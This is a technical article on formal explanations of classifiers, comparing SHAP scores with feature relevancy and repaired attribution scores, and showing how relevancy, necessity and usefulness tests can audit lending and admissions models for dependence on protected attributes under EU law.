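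An irrelevant feature can have the largest score. One example is a classifier that accepts when x₄ = 1 and exactly one of x₁, x₂ and x₃ equals 0. It rejects (1,1,1,1). Changing any one of the first three features would make it accept, so all three are necessary. Together they guarantee rejection whatever the value of x₄, so feature 4 is irrelevant. The exact scores are −23/192, or about −0.12, for each necessary feature and 11/64, or about 0.17, for feature 4. Here too, the irrelevant feature counts against the decision, because acceptance requires x₄ = 1.

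Huang and Marques-Silva also trained models on six public datasets with 6 to 10 binary features. Depending on the dataset, an irrelevant feature had a larger score than a relevant one in 3.1% to 59.4% of the instances, and the share was over half on three datasets. No relevant feature scored zero. In one rejected input with nine features, features 4 and 6 had the second and third highest scores, though both were irrelevant. They were the only two features with the value 1, so they may well be further examples of features that favoured acceptance. The datasets are mostly artificial logic problems, such as a multiplexer and a parity function, so the results are little guide to how often irrelevant features would outscore relevant ones on credit or medical data.

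Yu and colleagues give a more practical example using a small boosted-tree model that predicts income. One prediction has two minimal explanations: {education, working hours} and {education, marital status}. SHAP gives a non-zero score to family relationship, which is irrelevant, and does not rank education first, even though education is necessary.

Part of such an error may come from the SHAP tool, which only approximates the exact scores. On the six datasets, it ranked the features in the same order as the exact scores for 3.53% of 3,200 instances. This criterion is strict, since one swapped pair counts as a failure and ten features form 45 pairs. Still, more than eight pairs were in the wrong order for about 30% of the instances.

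### Two meanings of "no influence"

The dispute is over whether an importance score should be zero for irrelevant features and only for them, not over the mathematics of these examples. Huang and Marques-Silva concede that a mere difference between two measures could be dismissed, but they reply that an irrelevant feature should have no importance and a relevant feature should have some.

SHAP scores do reflect influence in another sense. With independent inputs, fixing a feature that is not useful never changes the classifier's average output, so the feature's score is zero for every instance. Feature 2 of the three-rule classifier is useful, and learning that x₂ = 1 raises the chance of acceptance from 1/2 to 5/8. A person who asks what counted for and against them would want to know this. Relevancy does not capture this effect, nor does it distinguish a feature that occurs in one minimal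 explanation out of a million from one that occurs in nearly all of them.

SHAP scores and relevancy also depend on different sets. If S is already sufficient, adding a feature does not change the average, so the whole SHAP score comes from sets that do not guarantee the decision. For feature 2, these were ∅, {3}, {4} and {3,4}, and none of them becomes sufficient when feature 2 is added. SHAP counts every change in the average, whereas relevancy depends only on whether adding the feature makes a set sufficient. Marques-Silva and Huang suspect that this difference causes the problem, and they think some of the sets that SHAP averages over should not count.

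The choice of ν also affects whether SHAP scores agree with relevancy. In an example from *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, a model outputs 1 when x₁ = 1. When x₁ = 0, it outputs −1/2 if x₂ = 0 and 3/2 if x₂ = 1. For the input (1,1), feature 1 alone guarantees the output, yet the SHAP scores are 0 for feature 1 and 1/4 for feature 2. If ν instead averages a variable that is 1 when the output equals 1 and 0 otherwise, the scores become 1/2 and 0, in line with relevancy. This recoding does not fix the scores for a classifier with two classes, because it at most reverses their signs.

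In 2025, Zezhen He and Yaron Shaposhnik acknowledged SHAP's reported limitations but cited its effectiveness and its part in discoveries published in leading journals. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* quotes their work, replies that "rigor cannot be established by popularity", and calls for a reassessment of the most significant conclusions drawn with SHAP. A score can help scientists find patterns and still be the wrong tool for deciding whether a feature belongs to any minimal explanation. The critics' own work has had a mixed reception. NeurIPS rejected *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* in 2023, while *Communications of the ACM* published a revised version of *Explainability is NOT a Game* in 2024.

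### Changing the value function

The critics' main fix keeps Shapley's formula but replaces the average output with a value ν(S) that is 1 if S is sufficient and 0 otherwise. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* calls the results corrected SHAP scores.

A feature t now gets a positive contribution from each set S for which S ∪ {t} is sufficient and S is not, and zero from every other set. By the two-check lemma, such a set S exists exactly when t is relevant. The corrected score is therefore positive for relevant features and zero for irrelevant ones. It also works when the classes are names instead of numbers.

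The score of t is also the probability that t is the feature that makes the fixed set sufficient when features are fixed one by one in a random order. In the three-rule example, a sufficient set needs feature 1 and at least one of features 3 and 4. Feature 1 completes such a set unless it comes before both 3 and 4, so its score is 2/3. Features 3 and 4 get 1/6 each, and feature 2 gets 0.

The price is the sign. All corrected scores are non-negative, so they no longer tell which features spoke against the decision.

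### Scores built from minimal explanations

A feature can also be scored by the share of all minimal explanations that contain it. Yu and colleagues call this share formal feature attribution and calculated it for boosted trees. It is 0 exactly when the feature is irrelevant and 1 exactly when the feature is necessary, so it shows both whether a feature is relevant and whether it is necessary. Their weighted version counts each explanation of size k as 1/k instead of 1, which gives short explanations more weight.

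Biradar, Izza and colleagues (2023), in *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations*, independently arrived at the same two scores, but without dividing by the number of explanations. They call these the Holler–Packel and Deegan–Packel indices, after measures of voting power. They also add the responsibility index, which is 1/k if the smallest minimal explanation containing the feature has k features, and 0 if no minimal explanation contains it.

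| Score for the rejected input (0,1,0,0) | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, exact | −3/8 | 1/12 | −1/12 | −1/8 |
| Corrected SHAP | 2/3 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Formal feature attribution | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Weighted version | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Responsibility | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The repaired scores give zero to the same features but rank the rest differently. Responsibility gives the necessary feature the same score as the other two features. In a loan example from Biradar and colleagues, the minimal explanations are {age, purpose}, {credit score} and {bank balance}. Formal feature attribution gives all four features 1/3. Responsibility gives 1/2 to age and purpose and 1 to credit score and bank balance, while the corrected SHAP scores are 1/12 for the first pair and 5/12 for the second. The three methods therefore differ on how much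 more the credit score mattered than age.

Biradar and colleagues justify their indices with axioms, and prove that each index is the only score that satisfies its own set of axioms. They also prove that some reasonable requirements conflict. Suppose that a feature's score may depend only on the minimal explanations that contain it, that features in symmetrical positions score the same, that irrelevant features score zero, and that the scores for each decision sum to 1. If {1} is the only minimal explanation, feature 1 must score 1. If {1} and {2} are the minimal explanations, symmetry gives each feature 1/2. But the explanations containing feature 1 are the same in both cases, so by the first requirement its score should be the same too. Corrected SHAP scores and the weighted version of formal feature attribution always sum to 1, so a feature's score can fall merely because the decision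 has another explanation without it, which makes it risky to compare scores between two applicants.

Biradar and colleagues tested feature scores on models built to hide a bias. These models use only a sensitive feature for realistic inputs but switch to harmless features for inputs that look artificial, like many of those that explanation tools generate. On criminal-risk data for 6,172 defendants, SHAP ranked race first in 41.6% of the test cases. LIME, which fits a simple model to outputs near the instance, never ranked race among the top three. Scores computed from complete lists of minimal explanations ranked race first in 84.5% to 94.6% of the cases, depending on the index and on which tool the model was designed to fool.

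The result is encouraging, but features could share a rank, and the responsibility index also ranked each of the two harmless features first in about 60% of the cases. The models were designed to deceive SHAP and LIME, so the comparison does not show how the indices would perform on models designed to deceive them.

### What the scores cost

Exact SHAP scores can be computed in polynomial time for d-DNNF circuits when all inputs are equally likely. Huang and Marques-Silva observe that, unless P = NP, no score that is zero exactly for irrelevant features can be computed in polynomial time for these circuits, because checking whether it is zero would decide relevancy, which is NP-complete for them. Yu and colleagues make a similar argument for DNF classifiers, where this check is Σ₂ᵖ-hard.

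Deciding relevancy is in P for decision trees, so that argument does not rule out a fast method for them. Formal feature attribution is still hard to compute in general, because counting the minimal explanations that contain a feature is #P-complete. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* reports that no polynomial-time method is known for corrected SHAP scores either. In fact, computing them is #P-hard even for decision trees, by a reduction from counting the vertex covers of a graph, which are the sets of vertices that include at least one endpoint of every edge.

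As in the reduction for groups of features, a tree can have exactly the covers of a network as its sufficient sets. Take a network with n points, and add a point u and j more points joined only to u. Let every point join at a random time between 0 and 1. When u joins at time p, it completes a cover exactly when the points already present cover the original network and at least one of the j points is missing. The corrected score of u is therefore

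∫₀¹ C(p)(1 − pʲ) dp,

where C(p) is the probability that a random set containing each original point with probability p is a cover. C is a polynomial of degree at most n, and the scores for j = 1, …, n + 1 determine it. (If two such polynomials gave the same scores, their difference D would satisfy ∫₀¹ D(p)²(1 − p) dp = 0, so D would be zero.) The number of covers is 2ⁿ·C(1/2), and counting covers is #P-complete.

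Linear models with small whole-number weights are an exception. Their corrected scores are the Shapley values of a weighted voting game, which an algorithm can compute quickly by tabulating the reachable totals.

In other cases, approximation is the practical option. Yu and colleagues approximate formal feature attribution by stopping before they have listed every minimal explanation. They search for minimal contrastive sets because this produces explanations early as a by-product, whereas a search for minimal explanations must first collect many contrastive sets. The explanations found first are not a random sample, so a partial list has no general error bound.

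The tool nuSHAP estimates corrected SHAP scores by drawing random orders of the features and counting how often each feature completes a sufficient set. A relevant feature that rarely completes one may never do so in the sampled orders, so an estimate of zero does not prove irrelevance.

In the published experiments, nuSHAP checked sufficiency only against the inputs that SHAP had sampled, not against the model's whole input space. It took 1.5 to 4.5 seconds per instance on ten tabular datasets and 49 seconds on images of handwritten digits, where SHAP took 281 seconds. These times do not include the hard sufficiency checks needed for a guarantee about a forest or a neural network. Using a sample can also introduce errors in determining which features are relevant, and these errors affect the scores.

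*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* concludes from the same experiments that the two tools' rankings are essentially uncorrelated. But on a scale where 1 means identical top features, the average agreement it reports ranges from 0 on the digit images to 0.84 on iris, a dataset of flower measurements with only four features.

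## What the answers tell an auditor

In the loan example, the bank's majority classifier uses steady income (feature 1), a clean repayment record (feature 2) and a protected attribute (feature 3). An auditor who asks about feature 3 gets different answers for different applicants.

| Applicant | Decision | Decision if only feature 3 changes | Minimal explanations | Feature 3 is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
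| (1,0,1,1) | loan | refusal | {1,3} | necessary |
| (1,1,1,1) | loan | loan | {1,2}, {1,3}, {2,3} | relevant, not necessary |
| (1,1,0,1) | loan | loan | {1,2} | irrelevant |

If the attribute is necessary, changing it alone can change this applicant's decision. The applicant (1,0,1,1), who has a poor repayment record, would have been refused if feature 3 had the other value.

If the attribute is relevant but not necessary, the bank would have made the same decision about this applicant whatever the attribute's value. The attribute could still matter if her other features changed. The applicant (1,1,1,1) could lose her clean repayment record and still get the loan, but only because of feature 3. An applicant without a clean record already depends on feature 3.

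If the attribute is irrelevant, the model may still use it for other people, as this one does.

The applicants (1,1,1,1) and (1,1,0,1) differ only in the protected attribute and both get the loan, yet the attribute is relevant for one and irrelevant for the other. In a monotonic classifier like this one, the attribute is irrelevant to every approval of a person with the unfavourable value and to every refusal of a person with the favourable value. An auditor who examined only successful applicants from the disadvantaged group would therefore find the attribute irrelevant every time, however heavily the model penalised that group. The attribute can be relevant only when the model approves someone from the favoured group or refuses someone from the disadvantaged group, so those are the decisions to examine.

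### Finding the other applicant

When an attribute is relevant, the auditor can use the method from the proof that relevant features are useful to turn an explanation that contains it into two applicants who differ only in that attribute and get different decisions. For (1,1,1,1) and the explanation {1,3}, the method gives (1,0,0,1), whom the bank refuses, and (1,0,1,1), whom it approves. The explanation {2,3} gives (0,1,0,1) and (0,1,1,1), who both have a clean record but no steady income.

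Finding the refused applicant takes no extra work if the auditor used the guess-and-refine loop. The loop returns "yes" only after a sufficiency check without the attribute has failed, and the input that made the check fail is that applicant. Anyone with access to the model can check the pair, even if the bank disputes how the auditor found it.

### Biased decisions and biased classifiers

Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, gave these observations a precise form for classifiers with two-valued features. They first fix a list of protected features, which should not influence the decision. A decision is biased if changing only protected features can change it. A classifier is biased if at least one of its decisions is. They then prove two theorems:

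- A decision is biased if and only if each of its minimal explanations contains at least one protected feature.
- A classifier is biased if and only if at least one of its decisions has a minimal explanation that contains a protected feature.

With a single protected feature, a decision is biased exactly when that feature is necessary for it, and a classifier is biased exactly when the feature is useful for it. The theorem about classifiers is then the same as Capdevielle and Cifuentes's later result that a feature is useful exactly when it is relevant to some decision.

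Together, the theorems let an auditor use an unbiased decision to prove that a classifier is biased. *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* (2020) states that if some but not all of a decision's explanations contain protected features, the decision is unbiased, but the classifier is certain to make a biased decision about someone else.

Darwiche and Hirth illustrate this with an invented college admissions classifier. Its features are passing the entrance exam (E), being a first-time applicant (F), good grades (G), work experience (W) and a rich hometown (R), which is protected. The college admits applicants who meet any of these conditions:

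- they passed the exam, are applying for the first time, and have good grades or work experience;
- they passed the exam, have applied before and come from a rich hometown;
- they have good grades, work experience and a rich hometown.

Scott, Robin and April all passed the exam and have good grades and work experience. The college admits all three.

| Applicant | First application | Rich hometown | Minimal explanations | Hometown is |
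|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scott | no | yes | {E,F,R}, {E,G,R}, {E,R,W}, {G,R,W} | necessary |
| Robin | yes | yes | {E,F,G}, {E,F,W}, {E,G,R}, {E,R,W}, {G,R,W} | relevant, not necessary |
| April | yes | no | {E,F,G}, {E,F,W} | irrelevant |

The decision about Scott is biased, since the college would refuse him if he came from a poorer town. The decision about Robin is not biased, but an auditor can use her explanation {E,G,R} to find Scott's case. The auditor keeps her exam result and grades fixed and looks for an applicant the college refuses, such as a repeat applicant with work experience and no rich hometown. Changing only that applicant's hometown to a rich one gives Scott's profile, which the college admits.

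An auditor would see no sign of any of this in April's decision. Darwiche and Hirth warn that a classifier may be biased even if no protected feature occurs in the explanations of a particular decision.

"Biased" here refers only to dependence on a protected feature, whether the dependence helps or harms the person and whether or not there is a good reason for it. It does not refer to differences in how groups fare on average.

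### One protected feature or several

With several protected features, testing each one separately can miss a biased decision. Darwiche and Hirth describe a simpler classifier that admits anyone who has good grades and either passed the exam, is male or comes from a rich hometown. Sex and hometown are protected. Bob is a man with good grades who failed the exam and comes from a rich hometown. His admission has two minimal explanations: he has good grades and is male, or he has good grades and comes from a rich hometown.

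Neither protected feature is necessary. If Bob were a woman, the college would still admit him because of his hometown, and if he came from a poorer town, it would still admit him because of his sex. But each explanation contains one of the two features, so the decision is biased. The college refuses Nancy, who differs from Bob only in these two features.

The right way to test a group of protected features is to free them all at once and check whether the remaining features guarantee the decision. If they do, some minimal explanation contains no protected feature; otherwise, every minimal explanation contains at least one. This proves the theorem about decisions in the same way as the one-feature test for necessity does.

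The group test still takes little computation when the list of protected features is short. Features with 2, 6 and 80 values have 960 combinations, so the auditor needs 959 evaluations besides the original one. As the list grows, the test becomes a general sufficiency check, which is hard for forests and neural networks.

Testing the protected features one at a time is enough to find out whether any of the classifier's decisions depend on them. If changing several of them together alters a decision, changing them one by one must alter it at some step. For example, changing Bob's sex gives Heather, a woman with good grades and a rich hometown who failed the exam, and the college admits her. Changing Heather's hometown gives Nancy, whom the college rejects, so the two decisions differ because of hometown alone.

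Darwiche and Hirth show how to test a decision for bias in linear time when the classifier is an ordered decision diagram. They offer no such method for deciding whether a protected feature is relevant, meaning that it occurs in some minimal explanation. That problem is NP-complete for these diagrams.

### Does a relevant attribute break the law?

Huang and colleagues (2023) write that an explanation containing a sensitive feature, such as age, gender or ethnic origin, "would represent a violation" of regulations. They cite the EU's 2016 data protection rules, an EU expert group's 2019 ethics guidelines and the 2021 proposal for the AI Act. EU law as of late 2026 does not support such a general claim, as the rules on consumer credit show.

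The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* covers consumer credit other than mortgages. Article 18 prohibits lenders from using special categories of data to assess a consumer's creditworthiness. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines these categories, which include ethnic origin, religion and health, but not age or sex. A lender whose model takes ethnic origin as an input therefore has a legal problem even if the feature is irrelevant to every decision. An auditor can find this problem just by reading the list of inputs.

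Article 6 of the directive prohibits discrimination on the grounds listed in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which include age and sex. But the article allows different conditions of access to credit where objective criteria justify them. A lender that refuses 16-year-olds because they generally cannot sign a binding loan contract is unlikely to be acting unlawfully, even though age will occur in explanations of those refusals.

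EU equality directives define direct discrimination by comparing how someone is treated with how another person is, or would be, treated in a comparable situation. The one-feature test makes this kind of comparison for the actual applicant. If the attribute is relevant but not necessary, the comparison shows no difference for her, and the evidence of different treatment comes from the pair of other applicants. A court would still have to decide whether those two applicants' situations are comparable and whether the lender has a justification.

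The AI Act does not make relevance a violation either. It classes credit assessment as a high-risk use and requires providers of such systems to look for bias and correct it, but it does not define bias in terms of explanations. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the act in July, and the National Law Review reports that the obligations for these systems now apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. The GDPR may also change. The Council of the EU announced its position on amendments on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026), but it still has to negotiate them with the European Parliament.

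Relevance is therefore better treated as a reason to investigate than as a violation. The claim by Huang and colleagues would hold if a rule forbade a model's decisions to depend on the attribute at all. Under that rule, however, the classifier would be unlawful because the attribute is useful, and the explanation would only be evidence of its usefulness.

### Proxies

A model can disadvantage a group without using the protected attribute. Suppose the bank replaces feature 3 with a postcode indicator that equals 1 for 90% of men and 10% of women. Sex is no longer an input, so it cannot be relevant to any decision. But if the same shares hold among applicants with a steady income and a poor repayment record, the bank approves 90% of the men and 10% of the women in that group. EU law calls it indirect discrimination when a neutral-looking criterion puts a group at a particular disadvantage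 without adequate justification.

Proxies also arise unintentionally. One of the datasets on which Capdevielle and Cifuentes trained decision trees contains both the temperature and the perceived temperature. The importance of each varied a lot from tree to tree, and they think some trees probably learned to use one and some the other. In their trees for income, marital status sometimes seemed to replace family relationship. The relationship feature has the values "husband" and "wife", which reveal many people's sex, so a tree can use that information without testing the feature for sex. Whether sex is relevant may then depend on chance in training.

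An auditor can declare the proxy a protected feature. Darwiche and Hirth give zip code as an example of a protected feature, alongside gender and ethnicity. In the modified loan model, postcode is relevant to the approval of an applicant with all three advantages. In the group test, the auditor can change postcode and sex together. Changing features together also helps with the income data, where changing sex alone would produce a female "husband".

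But the auditor must already know which features are proxies. Finding them requires records that link the inputs to the protected attribute, and they may be sensitive. The AI Act's new Article 4a lets providers of high-risk systems process special categories of data, under safeguards, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

An auditor can also sensibly treat only a limited number of features as protected. Almost every feature in a credit model correlates somewhat with age or sex. If all of them are protected, every decision counts as biased, because changing all the features can always produce the other class.

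Restricting the definitions to possible inputs reveals a proxy only if it matches the protected feature exactly. Suppose the auditor adds sex as a feature that the model does not use, and everyone's postcode indicator matches their sex. Steady income and being male then guarantee the loan for every possible applicant, so sex is relevant. If the indicator matched for only 90% of applicants, a man with steady income, the other postcode and a poor repayment record would be refused, so sex would be irrelevant again.

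### Many features may be relevant

In the experiments with random forests, between 22% and 99% of the randomly chosen features were relevant, depending on the dataset. Capdevielle and Cifuentes suggest that relevancy may be too weak a property for ranking features because so many features can be relevant. Learning that sex is relevant to a decision may therefore not help an auditor distinguish it from most other inputs.

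This is a sound objection to using relevancy as a measure of importance. It matters less if the attribute is supposed to have no influence at all, because the number of other relevant features is then irrelevant. However, under Darwiche and Hirth's definition, a classifier is biased if changing that attribute alone alters the prediction for even one pair of inputs among billions. Capdevielle and Cifuentes found race among the least informative features in their income trees, but if changing race alone alters one prediction, the tree is as biased under this definition as a tree that tests only race.

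The auditor can measure how often the attribute matters in practice by applying the one-feature test to the bank's own records. This gives the number of applicants whose decision would change if only the attribute changed. For 100,000 past applicants and an attribute with two values, the test takes 100,000 additional evaluations of the model. Two banks with the same model can get very different numbers. If every customer of one bank has a steady income and a clean record, changing the attribute alone would change none of that bank's decisions, even though the attribute is relevant to the approval of every customer with the favourable value.

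### Applicants who cannot exist

The pair of inputs that proves a classifier biased may describe impossible people, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience. The attribute may then be relevant only because the definitions count inputs that the bank will never see.

The auditor should therefore check whether both applicants in the pair could exist before drawing conclusions. If they could, the pair proves bias, even if other inputs are impossible. If either could not, the auditor can add the missing constraint and search for another pair. Asking whether the attribute is relevant among possible inputs cannot replace this check, because under constraints a feature can be relevant even if the model ignores it.

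### Access to the model

Answering "irrelevant" requires a guarantee about every input, so the auditor needs the model itself or an exact translation of it into logic. *On Deciding Feature Membership in Explanations of SDD & Related Classifiers* describes formal explanations as rigorous with respect to the model's logical representation. If the translation leaves out a step, such as rounding incomes before they enter the model, the guarantee may not hold for the bank's actual decisions.

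An exact translation is sometimes available. Darwiche and Hirth use an existing algorithm to compile a Bayesian network, a model built from conditional probabilities, into an ordered decision diagram that makes the same decision on every input. For complex models, Marques-Silva describes work that explains a simpler model trained to approximate the original, so the answers are guaranteed only for the simpler model.

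An auditor who can only submit inputs and read decisions can still decide whether an attribute with few values is necessary. The auditor can also prove that the classifier is biased by finding a suitable pair of inputs, perhaps with the help of an approximate model, and submitting both to the real one. This does not prove that the attribute is relevant to the original applicant's decision, because that would require a guarantee about the real model. Failing to find a pair also does not prove that the model never uses the attribute.

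### When the usefulness test is enough

An auditor who only wants to know whether the model ever uses the attribute should test usefulness. This is often easier than testing relevancy, for example with DNF classifiers and ordered diagrams. If the attribute is not useful, it is irrelevant to every decision, so the auditor doesn't need to examine the decisions one by one.

Relevancy also links the attribute to a particular person. The attribute is relevant if it occurs in at least one minimal explanation that the bank could correctly give her, even if the bank prefers to give her a different one.

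Relevancy also shows whether the attribute protects this applicant against other changes. No change to her repayment record alone could lose her the loan, but changing both the record and the protected attribute could. Usefulness only guarantees that the attribute affects the decision for some applicant, who may have little in common with her.

An applicant who complains that the bank refused her because of her sex needs neither test. She wants to know whether the bank would have approved her if her sex had been different, which the one-feature test shows. If several protected features are involved, she needs the group test instead.

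### Evidence from real audits

None of the papers discussed here reports using relevancy or necessity to audit a system in operation. Darwiche and Hirth's colleges are invented, as is the hiring example in *On Deciding Feature Membership in Explanations of SDD & Related Classifiers*. Huang and colleagues used public benchmark datasets and picked the target features at random, so their experiments measure how fast the method runs and reveal little about sensitive attributes. Biradar and colleagues came closer to an audit by using data on criminal defendants, but they studied scores built from explanations, and the models they tested were designed to be biased.

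It is therefore unknown how often testing for relevancy would lead an auditor to a different conclusion from testing for usefulness and necessity, which takes less computation. One could find out by taking a lender's model and past applications, testing the protected attributes for usefulness and necessity, and then checking whether also testing them for relevancy changes the auditor's findings.
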